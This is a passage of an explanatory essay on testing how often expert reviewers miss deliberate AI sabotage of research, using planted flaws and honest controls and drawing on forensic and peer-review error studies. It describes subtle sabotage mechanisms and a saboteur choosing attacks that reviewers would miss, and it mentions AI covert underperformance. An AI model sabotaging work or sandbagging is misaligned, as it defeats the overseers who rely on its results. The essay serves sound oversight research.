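# Measuring how often expert reviewers miss deliberately subtle AI sabotage

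## Why missed sabotage is counted on planted cases

AI systems now write software and run experiments for the companies that build them, and people check part of that work before anyone relies on it. Most of the flaws these reviewers encounter are honest mistakes, but some could be sabotage, meaning flaws the AI system added on purpose to make a program fail or a study reach a wrong conclusion. Sabotage of safety research is the most worrying kind, because a system whose goals differ from its developers' could spoil the experiments meant to detect that difference. Human review is one defence, and its effectiveness depends largely on the share of sabotaged cases that reviewers miss, which can't be measured from ordinary work.

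Suppose a reviewer approves 500 pieces of work in a year, and two later turn out to contain sabotage. The other 498 could include no sabotaged work or fifty pieces of it, and there is no way to tell from the log. The two known cases are also probably clumsier than any still hidden, since people go on believing the results of good sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, expect that in real use the truth behind a suspected sabotage will often stay unresolved, so reviewers would not learn from their errors.

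Forensic laboratories have had this problem for a century. An examiner compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print, or two fired bullets with each other, and decides whether they share a source. Usually nobody knows the true source, and even a conviction doesn't confirm the decision, because the conviction may rest on the examiner's own testimony. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told a court that the unit's error rate was one in 11 million, reasoning that the FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised the White House, pointed out that the witness had wrongly assumed every error had been discovered.

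The solution is to test people on cases whose answers the testers already know. For AI work, testers put a known flaw into some cases (planted cases) and mix them with comparable cases without one (honest controls). Shenoy and colleagues did this with ten research questions in AI safety. One human researcher played the saboteur and, for each sabotaged project, gave the organisers a written list of the tricks used and their intended effects. That list was the ground truth, the correct answer that testers have but reviewers do not see. The organisers could then count what 25 reviewers had missed, and found that the reviewers distinguished sabotaged from honest projects little better than chance.

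### Four outcomes and two rates

Each verdict on a test case falls into one of four cells. The numbers below come from an invented test with 40 planted cases and 60 honest controls.

| | Sabotaged case | Honest case |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Hit: 30 | False alarm: 12 |
| **Reviewer clears it** | Miss: 10 | Correct clearance: 48 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 |

Two rates summarise the table:

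miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + hits) = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct clearances) = 12 ÷ 60 = 20%

The forensic literature uses the same formulas under other names. A "positive" there is a declared match, so the miss rate is called the false negative rate (the share of same-source pairs that the examiner wrongly separates) and the false-alarm rate is called the false positive rate (the share of different-source pairs that the examiner wrongly matches). Forensic papers also report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

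Each rate is a share of a column in the table, but it can easily be misread as a share of a row. The reviewer in the example cleared 58 cases, of which 10 were sabotaged, so about 17% of the clearances were wrong. That share differs from the 25% miss rate, and it would change if the testers had planted fewer flaws. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) makes the same mistake when it explains a false positive rate of 0.1% as one error in every 1,000 declared matches. The rate is actually a share of the pairs that did not match.

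Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A reviewer who flags all 100 cases has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%, which doesn't help developers tell sabotaged cases from clean ones. A reviewer who clears every case has the opposite rates and is no more helpful. In *The Neglected Error*, Cuellar (2025) compares this to a car alarm that is sensitive enough to catch every thief but also goes off when a bird lands on the roof, so the owner stops listening. Cuellar reviewed 28 validity studies of firearms comparison and found that fewer than half reported both rates.

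Forensic science has studied false matches more closely than misses, perhaps partly because legal tradition holds it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In sabotage review, misses matter more. A false alarm wastes an expert's afternoon and may delay a project, whereas a miss may put a corrupted safety result into use. Anyone borrowing figures from forensic science therefore needs to check which of the two errors they describe.

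Reviewers can also rate their suspicion, say from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. The testers then have to pick a threshold above which a case counts as flagged, and the miss and false-alarm rates depend on that threshold. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. A measure called AUROC avoids this choice by giving the chance that a randomly picked sabotaged case has a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked honest one, with ties counting as half. If three sabotaged cases score 80, 60 and 30, and two honest ones score 50 and 20, the sabotaged case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC describes how well a reviewer ranks cases, but a laboratory that must approve or reject a piece of work still needs a threshold and the miss and false-alarm rates at that threshold.

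Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of reviewed cases that contain sabotage. It was 40% in the invented test, and testers often choose a share near half to collect enough cases of each kind. In real work, prevalence may be tiny, and then most flags will be false alarms even if the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Those rates may also change, because reviewers who expect to find almost nothing may search differently from those who expect sabotage in half the cases.

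A test can also be declared, meaning the reviewers know they are being tested, or blind, meaning the planted case is mixed in with their ordinary work and they take it for real. PCAST's example of a blind test is the US airport security agency sending weapons in luggage through its own checkpoints to see how often screeners find them. PCAST considered blind testing the ideal because people behave differently when they know they are being measured, but it did not yet think it realistic to require blind tests of every forensic laboratory.

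### How forensic science came to measure itself

For most of its history, fingerprint comparison had no measured error rate. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014) reports virtually no scientific studies of how often examiners erred until a few years earlier. It also records that practitioners sometimes called the method "infallible", or claimed it had a "zero error rate" if an experienced examiner applied it properly.

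The case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, did much to end that confidence. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. A computer search of the FBI's files returned 20 candidate prints, and on 19 March an FBI examiner concluded that the fingerprint was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. On 13 April, the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison with Mayfield was negative. The FBI examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness.

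*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) gives the following dates. On 19 May, a court-appointed independent expert also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, after two weeks in custody, and the government dropped the proceeding four days later. The FBI apologised.

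Four experienced people had looked at the same print and given the same wrong answer, under a professional standard that demanded 100 percent certainty. The Office of the Inspector General traced the error partly to bad luck and partly to the examiners' method. Ten points in the Madrid print fitted both men's fingerprints, an extremely unusual degree of similarity. Having found so much agreement, the examiners began to "find" further features in the unclear parts of the print because Mayfield's clear prints had suggested them. They explained away each difference separately, without asking how many such explanations were too many for one match. When the Spanish result arrived, the laboratory was too confident in its own examiners to take the warning as seriously as it should have.

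How the mistake was discovered matters as much as what caused it. The files the FBI searched did not contain Daoud's prints, and each American check had confirmed the one before. Without the Spanish police, the match could have stayed in the records as a correct identification, and the 11-million calculation would have counted it as one. Experts can agree on a wrong answer, so measuring how often they err requires ground truth as well as their agreement.

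After the error, the FBI set up a committee to examine the scientific basis of fingerprint examination, which recommended black-box studies in 2006. In such a study, researchers give examiners comparisons with known answers and score only their conclusions. The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published one in 2011, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744.

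Meanwhile Congress had ordered a wider inquiry, which led to the National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Congress had asked mostly about resources, staffing and technology, but the committee also examined accuracy and error rates. It concluded that the whole system had "serious problems" and that much forensic evidence, including bitemarks and firearms comparison, was reaching juries "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

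PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) set out what an adequate measurement requires. PCAST argued that nobody can validate a method step by step if it depends on human judgement, because the procedure is in effect a black box inside the examiner's head. Researchers can only score the answers, across many examiners and many independent cases. The cases must resemble real ones in quality and difficulty. Neither the examiner nor anyone the examiner deals with may know the answers, the researchers must fix their analysis in advance, and people with no stake in the outcome should run the study. Experience, certification and professional consensus cannot replace such a study.

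Fingerprint comparison met these criteria, though PCAST thought many jurors would find its error rate surprisingly high. Firearms comparison did not meet them, because only one properly designed study existed. Bitemark analysis fell far short. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to object to the report's reasoning.

### How far the comparison carries

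Much of this also applies to people who review AI work. They too are trained specialists who judge without a fixed rule, for example when deciding whether an odd choice of training data is suspicious or merely hasty. The truth is just as hidden from them, so PCAST's argument against relying on experience holds here too. Someone can review code for twenty years without learning their miss rate if nobody tells them what they missed. Both groups also have more material than they can examine carefully. The 2009 committee devoted a section of its report to laboratories' case backlogs. Shenoy and colleagues gave each reviewer 90 minutes of active work on a project that had taken days or weeks, and they expect that in practice people will be able to audit only a very small part of what AI systems produce.

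Unlike the source of a fingerprint, a saboteur can adapt to the people checking the evidence. The nearest forensic equivalent is a database search, which picks out of millions of prints those most easily confused with the one from the crime scene, as it did with Mayfield. But the search isn't designed to exploit examiners' mistakes. A saboteur can study how reviewers work, attack only where detection seems unlikely, and submit honest work everywhere else. In the test by Shenoy and colleagues, the saboteur had to attack every question, even though it could predict moderately well which attacks reviewers would find hard to detect. A test that doesn't let the saboteur choose when to attack may therefore understate the miss rate. The same test may also overstate it, because the saboteur had already seen the honest result of each experiment and so knew which conclusion to overturn, which a real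 saboteur often would not know.

Sabotage also has no fixed form, unlike fingerprint comparison, where the question is always whether two marks share a source. One researcher produced 33 distinct sabotage mechanisms across 12 projects, ranging from poor training settings to experiments that tested a subtly different question from the one posed. Some involved no faulty code, so a reviewer could check every line and find each one correct. In one of these, the project tested whether an attacker could slip a hidden political bias into a model by controlling only the answers in its training data. In the honest run, the attack worked when a certain kind of model wrote those answers. The sabotaged run tested only a weaker kind and reported that strict filtering defeats the attack.

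This variety makes it hard to satisfy PCAST's requirement that test cases represent the population examiners meet in practice. Laboratories hold thousands of real fingerprints that test makers can imitate, but there are hardly any real cases of AI sabotage to sample. Current models do not appear to sabotage work on their own, as Shenoy and colleagues note, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. A test therefore contains the flaws its makers thought of, and its miss rate applies only to those. Shenoy and colleagues describe their figures as a calibration point, not an estimate for all possible attacks.

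A firearms examiner can decide whether two bullets came from the same gun without considering intent, but a reviewer who calls a project sabotaged is claiming that someone put a flaw there on purpose. One planted flaw in the 2026 test was a learning rate, the setting that governs how far a model changes at each training step, that was much too low. A tired but honest researcher could have typed the same number. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately left ordinary mistakes in their honest projects so that reviewers would have to distinguish them from sabotage. A reviewer who finds a real bug in an honest control and flags the project as sabotaged has therefore raised a false alarm, even if fixing the bug would improve the research.

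## Making the planted flaws and the honest controls

Testers can get flawed cases in three ways. They can collect work containing mistakes that someone has already found, edit a flaw into finished work, or have a researcher carry out a whole project badly on purpose. Natural mistakes look most like everyday work, but nobody knows how many more the same files contain. Editing in a flaw gives testers an exact record of what is wrong, though the edit may look out of place. A project sabotaged from the start is closest to the threat, but it is the hardest case in which to establish exactly what is wrong, because often no single line accounts for the difference between the bad version and the good one.

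### Mistakes that arose naturally

In a large recent test of this kind using published social science, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or the code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a journal article, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers had found errors in these articles during an earlier project and kept them private, so no team could look them up.

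Teams without AI found 1.70 major errors on average, teams assisted by ChatGPT found 0.74, and teams led by ChatGPT found 0.23. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by altering a variable in the main analysis. On average, teams missed about 85% of the known errors, and the reported differences between groups imply that teams without AI missed roughly 78%. The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current system would help. They are better evidence of how people perform, since people missed most of the known errors even with most of a working day to look.

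Even that figure may be too low, because testers can only list the natural mistakes that somebody has noticed. OpenAI ran into this problem when it built AI "critics" to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself with bugs paid contractors had inserted into its answers. The natural mistakes were less severe on average and typically easier for people to spot, which is unsurprising because a person had already caught each of them.

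Natural mistakes have another drawback for measuring missed sabotage: nobody chose them to overturn a conclusion. They are more useful in the honest controls.

### Flaws inserted into finished work

Medical journals have planted errors in papers since at least the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

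A larger trial at the *BMJ* followed. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. Two raters independently counted the planted errors that each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely (correlation 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, so they missed around 70%.

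The trial also tested whether training helps. After reviewing the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Six months after the training, the differences were no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although quality is a broader measure than the number of errors found.

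When a paper contains several planted flaws, the miss rate can depend heavily on whether it is counted by flaw or by verdict. In the *BMJ* trial, control-group reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of the reviewers recommended rejecting it. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. They also note that the *BMJ* wouldn't normally send its reviewers papers this poor. Planting a single flaw per case avoids both problems. Neither trial included an unaltered paper, so we can't tell how many reviewers would have rejected the sound version too.

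Some *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of them assumed the paper must be good because it had been published, while others realised that someone had altered their copy and looked harder. The organisers in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* chose articles from 2004 to 2007 because doctors in training were unlikely to have read them. This only partly solves the problem, since reviewers can still search for older articles and AI assistants may have memorised published work from their training data. Test makers should use unpublished work where they can.

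At OpenAI, contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per example. They caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to missing specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The critics are now outdated, but writing a description of each bug is still useful because raters who had the description agreed more often when judging the reviews.

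Editing work to insert a flaw can leave traces apart from the flaw itself. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from untouched code, and larger models did better than small ones, which struggled. A reviewer with a capable AI assistant might therefore detect the editing without understanding the flaw. Bugs devised by people may also differ from those an AI system would write. Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that an experienced reviewer can often catch a human slip by thinking differently, whereas AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong. The essay does not measure this difference, but its argument is a reason to insert flaws into AI-written work and to have AI systems write some of the flaws.

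### Whole projects done badly on purpose

Shenoy and colleagues commissioned new research instead of altering old work because a saboteur who runs a project from the beginning can also choose its design. A flaw inserted into an existing project has to fit a design that someone else chose. The honest report on each question served as the reference answer.

That reference is only one person's best effort under a limited budget. Shenoy and colleagues believe the honest runs reached the right conclusions, but they warn that comparing a report with an honest one can't prove it right or wrong. The testers know for certain which version contains the sabotage, but they are less sure that its conclusion is false, and even less sure which of several planted flaws made it false.

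Such projects are also expensive, and a single saboteur may repeat an idea. Two of the twelve sabotaged projects were nearly identical. A sensible test set would use insertions for most cases and include a few whole projects to cover flawed designs.

### What an honest control should contain

Past expert approval is a weak guarantee that a piece of work will make a good control, as a study of code review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports what four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, thought of 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automated tests, by AI systems dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years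 before, and told the maintainers only that some of the changes came from people.

The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes. If asking for revisions had counted as a flag, the false-alarm rate on known-good work would have been 32%. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the older changes.

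Most of these rejected changes were probably close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to something they would accept, and METR attributes part of the disagreement to personal taste in the final details. A maintainer can reasonably ask for clearer variable names without having detected sabotage. Reviewers in a sabotage test should therefore say whether they would accept each piece of work and, separately, whether they think someone planted a flaw in it. Only the second answer should be used to calculate the miss and false-alarm rates.

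METR corrected its results by dividing them by the 68%. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of an AI system's changes, METR reported 50%. This makes sense for a study of how useful AI-written code is, but in a sabotage test it would hide the false alarms the controls are meant to reveal. The testers should report the rate on honest work directly.

The study also points to a problem with taking all controls from people. A maintainer may recognise the style of AI-written code, so if an AI system wrote the planted cases and human programmers wrote the controls, reviewers could separate them by style alone. It is safer to make both from the same piece of work, keeping one copy honest and planting the flaw in the other. No reviewer should see both copies, because comparing them would expose the change. The testers can also make a harmless edit of similar size in the honest copy, so that signs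 of editing don't give away the flawed one.

Some controls should also contain ordinary mistakes, as the honest projects of Shenoy and colleagues did. The work by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that testers could find suitable examples in finished projects whose errors they have already documented but not published.

### Confirming that the flaw changes the result

If a planted flaw has no effect, a reviewer can reasonably ignore it, but the test still counts this as a miss. *BMJ* researchers could not rerun the clinical trials behind their altered papers, so they had to judge which errors were major. Testers can usually rerun software and computer experiments to check whether a flaw affects the results.

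Suppose an experiment measures how often a safety filter catches harmful requests. The testers run the clean version five times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and get results between 81% and 84%. With the flaw in place, five runs give 72% to 75%. Someone who did not plant the flaw repairs it from the written description alone, and the result returns to 82%. The flaw clearly changes the result, and the description is accurate enough to score reviewers against. If the flawed runs had given 80% to 83%, the testers should have dropped the case or called the flaw minor. They should also check that the change affects the report's conclusion, since a nine-point drop matters little if the report only claims that the filter works more than half the time.

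For ordinary software, the equivalent is an automated test that the clean program passes and the flawed one fails. The testers hide this test from the reviewers.

Checking becomes much harder when one case contains several flaws. Each can be present or absent, so *k* flaws give 2^*k* versions, and a project with six flaws has 64. Repairing the flaws one at a time requires fewer versions but can mislead. If either of two flaws is enough to reverse the conclusion, repairing one leaves the wrong conclusion in place, and the testers may decide that the repaired flaw was harmless. One of the sabotaged projects in the 2026 audit study contained six flaws, three of them classed as major, and Shenoy and colleagues did not carefully establish their separate effects by rerunning the experiment.

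They did check whether the sabotage as a whole had changed the conclusions. Three AI models compared each sabotaged report with its honest counterpart, ten times each, on a scale from 0 (equivalent answers) to 10 (opposite or fabricated ones). The averages ranged from 5.3 to 8.9, so every sabotaged report differed substantially from the honest one. Two honest researchers working on the same question would also differ somewhat, so testers who use such a scale should also score a few pairs of honest reports to learn how much difference is normal.

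Controls need checking too. Nobody can prove that a long piece of work has no flaws, but testers can show that it lacks the planted one if it passes the hidden test or if applying the repair changes nothing. Two experts who didn't help make the case should then search the control for longer than the reviewers will have and list any other mistakes. If a reviewer later reports something that isn't on the list, the testers can investigate it instead of automatically marking it wrong. The testers also need to know who or what produced the control. If an AI system wrote it unsupervised, they can only assume the work is honest, so work by people or closely supervised systems is more reliable.

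### Grading difficulty

A miss rate depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find. Reviewers who miss 10% of easy flaws, 40% of medium ones and 80% of hard ones would miss 43% overall if there were equal numbers of each. If 60% of the flaws were easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the same reviewers would miss only 26%. Since nobody knows the mix that real sabotage would have, the testers should fix the mix in advance and report the miss rate for each level separately.

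One way to set the levels is by the knowledge a reviewer needs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on two kinds of faulty code. Some programs contained textbook mistakes, such as counting one item too many. Others were wrong only by the conventions of a profession, such as charging a flat tax rate where the law sets rates by income bracket. Detection of the convention errors ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. For one program that estimated interest rates, all five AI reviews included concerns about the order of the data but approved the method that was wrong. Human reviewers would probably show a similar pattern but with different gaps, since a tax accountant would notice the flat rate immediately. The levels therefore have to suit the laboratory's reviewers.

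The person who plants a flaw can also estimate its difficulty, but only roughly. In the audit study, the saboteur's ratings correlated at 0.53 with how much the human auditors identified, across only eleven projects. Testers can get better evidence from a pilot, in which they show each case to a few people who will not take part in the main test and count how many find the flaw. They should not then discard the flaws that the pilot group caught. OpenAI's rule that a critic must sometimes overlook each bug was useful for producing hard training examples, but the same filter in a test would inflate the miss rate.

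Difficulty also varies with the kind of flaw. Reviewers of the *BMJ* papers most often detected biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, and were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. A test set needs several kinds of flaw at each level of difficulty, or its "hard" cases may all measure the same gap in knowledge. The teaching manuscripts for young doctors show a simple way to do this. The organisers put ten errors, drawn from a fixed list of topics in statistics and research methods, into each of five papers covering different study designs. The first and last papers were both randomised trials, so the residents' reviews could be compared fairly over time.

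### A worked specification

Suppose a laboratory wants to test the people who review its small machine-learning experiments. It starts with 36 finished, unpublished projects that its own researchers have supervised closely and can rerun within a day. For 24 of them, it makes one version with a planted flaw and one honest version. It uses the other 12 only as honest controls, which brings the total to 60 cases. That number is illustrative, and the real one depends on the precision the laboratory wants.

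| Cases | Number | How the testers make them | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished projects with one inserted flaw | 18 | Edit the code, data or analysis | The conclusion changes with the flaw and returns after repair |
| Projects with a flawed design from the start | 6 | A second researcher answers the question badly on purpose | Repeated honest runs reach a different conclusion |
| Honest versions of the same 24 projects | 24 | Make a harmless edit of similar size where the planted version has an edit | The conclusion is unchanged and the planted flaw is absent |
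| Other honest projects with ordinary mistakes | 12 | Leave the mistakes in place and list them | Project records show that nobody added the mistakes on purpose |

The 24 planted cases are split evenly into easy, medium and hard flaws, with the levels set by a pilot. The laboratory divides its reviewers into two groups. Each group receives 12 planted cases, four from each level, along with the honest versions of the other 12 projects and all 12 projects with ordinary mistakes. Every reviewer judges 36 projects, a third of them sabotaged, and never sees two versions of the same project.

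For each case, reviewers say whether they would accept the work, rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that someone planted a flaw, and describe the flaw they suspect. Two scorers who don't know the reviewers' identities compare the descriptions with the written record. Before the first review, the laboratory fixes that record, the difficulty levels and the threshold for a flag. At that point it also removes any planted case whose effect is no larger than the normal variation between honest runs, along with that case's honest twin.

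## Tests that reviewers know about

Once a laboratory has its cases, the simplest approach is to give the cases to reviewers and tell them they are being tested. Forensic scientists have run large declared tests since about 2011, in black-box studies with 150 or more examiners each. These studies show that even a carefully built test can produce a misleading miss rate, often because of choices researchers make after the answers come in.

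### How a black-box study works

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes the FBI and Noblis study mentioned earlier, whose design later studies have largely followed. Each of the 744 items in its pool paired a latent print, the often smudged mark a finger leaves on an object, with a clean reference print from a known person. The researchers knew which 21 people had left the latent prints, so they could be certain that both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224.

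The error rate depends heavily on which items are tested. For the different-finger pairs, Ulery and colleagues searched an FBI database covering 58 million people and picked reference prints that closely resembled the latent ones. Examiners still declared a false match in only about one comparison in 700. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* (Bécue and Champod, 2022) describes a test of 135 Chinese agencies on two deceptively similar pairs, with false positive rates of 15.9% and 28.1%. Neither result gives the error rate of fingerprint examiners in general.

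Researchers also have to keep examiners from learning or guessing the correct answers. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre. The staff who corresponded with examiners had no information about the specimens, which were prepared and scored by other staff who had no contact with examiners. Each set contained one questioned bullet or cartridge case and two fired from a known gun, with no guarantee of a match. If every questioned bullet had a match somewhere in the test, an examiner could pair the easy ones and get the rest by elimination. The share of matching sets also varied between 20% and 46%, so examiners could not work out how many matches remained.

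The specification in the previous section gave every reviewer 12 planted cases out of 36, a number reviewers would soon share with colleagues. Varying the number, say between 8 and 16, and keeping that range secret would be safer.

The answer key needs a second check. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that a file-naming error in a fingerprint study that began in 2022 turned an intended same-finger pair into a different-finger pair. A similar error in a sabotage test could make a reviewer who correctly cleared an honest project appear to have missed a flaw.

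Third, a laboratory testing reviewers of AI work should assign cases at random, as the 2011 study did. In that study, software gave each examiner a random selection of pairs in a set order and didn't let them return to earlier ones. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair, and none of them could choose the easy ones. If the laboratory normally sends statistical work to statisticians, it should randomise within each speciality, or it will measure how statisticians cope with unfamiliar code.

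Finally, examiners choose from fixed answers. In the 2011 study, they first saw the latent print alone and could declare it of "no value", which ended the item. Otherwise, they then saw the reference print and chose identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. The researchers scored only these choices. In a sabotage test, scoring this way would give credit to a reviewer who flagged a sabotaged project because of an imaginary flaw, so the earlier specification also requires a description of the flaw.

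### What the studies found

| Study | Examiners | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2022 | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Firearms, bullets | 173 | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Firearms, cartridge cases | the same 173 | 0.93% | 1.87% |

In the 2011 study, five examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons. Wrong exclusions were far more common, and 85% of examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of participants said they weren't aware of having made one since their training. The examiners had a median of ten years' experience, and Ulery and colleagues found no significant link between years of experience and the miss rate. Monson and colleagues also found no correlation between errors and experience. A laboratory therefore shouldn't test only its senior reviewers, or assume they would do better than the rest.

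The FBI and Noblis repeated the fingerprint study because the database had more than doubled and the search software had improved. According to the draft instructions for participants, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the worry was that searches would now return more convincing lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, analysed 14,224 answers from 156 examiners. Each examiner was assigned 20 same-finger and 80 different-finger pairs and didn't know the proportion. The study found no evidence that the false identification rate had risen.

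A single participant made most of the false identifications in that study, and excluding that person would have cut the rate by more than half. The firearms study had a similar pattern. About 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, and ten people made all 20 false matches. One examiner wrongly judged that four of nine matching sets of bullets did not match. When errors are this concentrated, a laboratory needs each reviewer's miss rate as well as the average, because the weakest reviewer may be the one who checks a saboteur's work.

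### The error that gets less attention

The false negative rate is higher than the false positive rate in every row of the table. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the gap in their study to a professional culture that treats false matches as more serious. Excluding a finger also usually takes less information than identifying one, and the same-finger pairs included more poor-quality prints. The professional guidelines they cite require a second examiner to verify identifications but make verification of exclusions optional. Bécue and Champod see the same preference for avoiding false matches across all the black-box studies of fingerprints. In a study of palm prints with 226 examiners, the false negative rate was 9.5% and the false positive rate was below 1%.

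Published research on firearms has the same slant. Of the 28 validity studies in Cuellar's review, about 45% reported both error rates, about 20% combined the two, and about 35% either did not report errors or had none. PCAST's table of firearms study results, which Cuellar reproduces, lists only false matches.

Such a one-sided test is easy to do well on. Bécue and Champod mention three assistant public defenders who took a commercial fingerprint proficiency test and made no false positive errors. A published response pointed out the high false negative rate. Someone who hesitates to declare a match will make few false matches, even without skill.

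Reviewers checking for sabotage can most easily avoid trouble by approving the work. A reviewer who wrongly accuses a colleague's project of sabotage will be criticised, whereas a miss may never be discovered. Testers should therefore publish the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together. They should never summarise a test by the share of correct answers, because a reviewer who approves everything gets 90% right if only a tenth of the cases are sabotaged.

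### Four miss rates from one set of answers

Even a study that reports misses has to choose what to divide them by. The 2022 fingerprint study collected 2,830 answers on same-finger pairs:

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Identification (correct) | 62.6% |
| Exclusion (wrong) | 4.2% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% |
| No value | 15.8% |

The wrong exclusions are 4.2% of all answers. If we leave out the "no value" answers, because those examiners never compared the two prints, the rate is 4.2 ÷ 84.3, or 5.0%. If we also leave out the inconclusive answers, the share of definite answers that were wrong is 4.2 ÷ 66.8, or 6.3%. If we instead count every answer that failed to identify two prints as coming from the same finger, the rate is about 37%. All four calculations are correct, but the largest result is nearly nine times the smallest.

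The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between studies. The well-known 7.5% figure from 2011 excludes "no value" answers, while the 4.2% figure from 2022 includes them, so comparing them directly exaggerates the improvement. The table below uses the same denominator in each row. Some of the 2011 figures come from a reanalysis in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025).

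| What counts as a miss, and out of what | 2011 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong exclusions, out of all answers | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Wrong exclusions, leaving out "no value" | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Wrong exclusions, out of definite answers | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Every failure to identify, out of all answers | about 68% | about 37% |

Misses fell by a fifth on the first measure and by more than half on the third. We can't conclude from any of the measures that examiners got better, because the two studies used different prints. The 2022 instructions also let examiners declare the reference print, not only the latent one, of no value.

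Firearms error rates also depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. For bullets from the same gun, examiners made 41 wrong eliminations, which is 2.9% of all their conclusions and 3.7% of the definite ones. They failed to identify 23% of these sets. For bullets from different guns, the false positive rate rises from 0.7% to 2.0% when inconclusive answers are excluded from the denominator.

Anyone running a sabotage test should publish the raw count of each answer, separately for planted cases and honest controls. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need instead of relying on the testers' choice.

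### Whether "inconclusive" is a mistake

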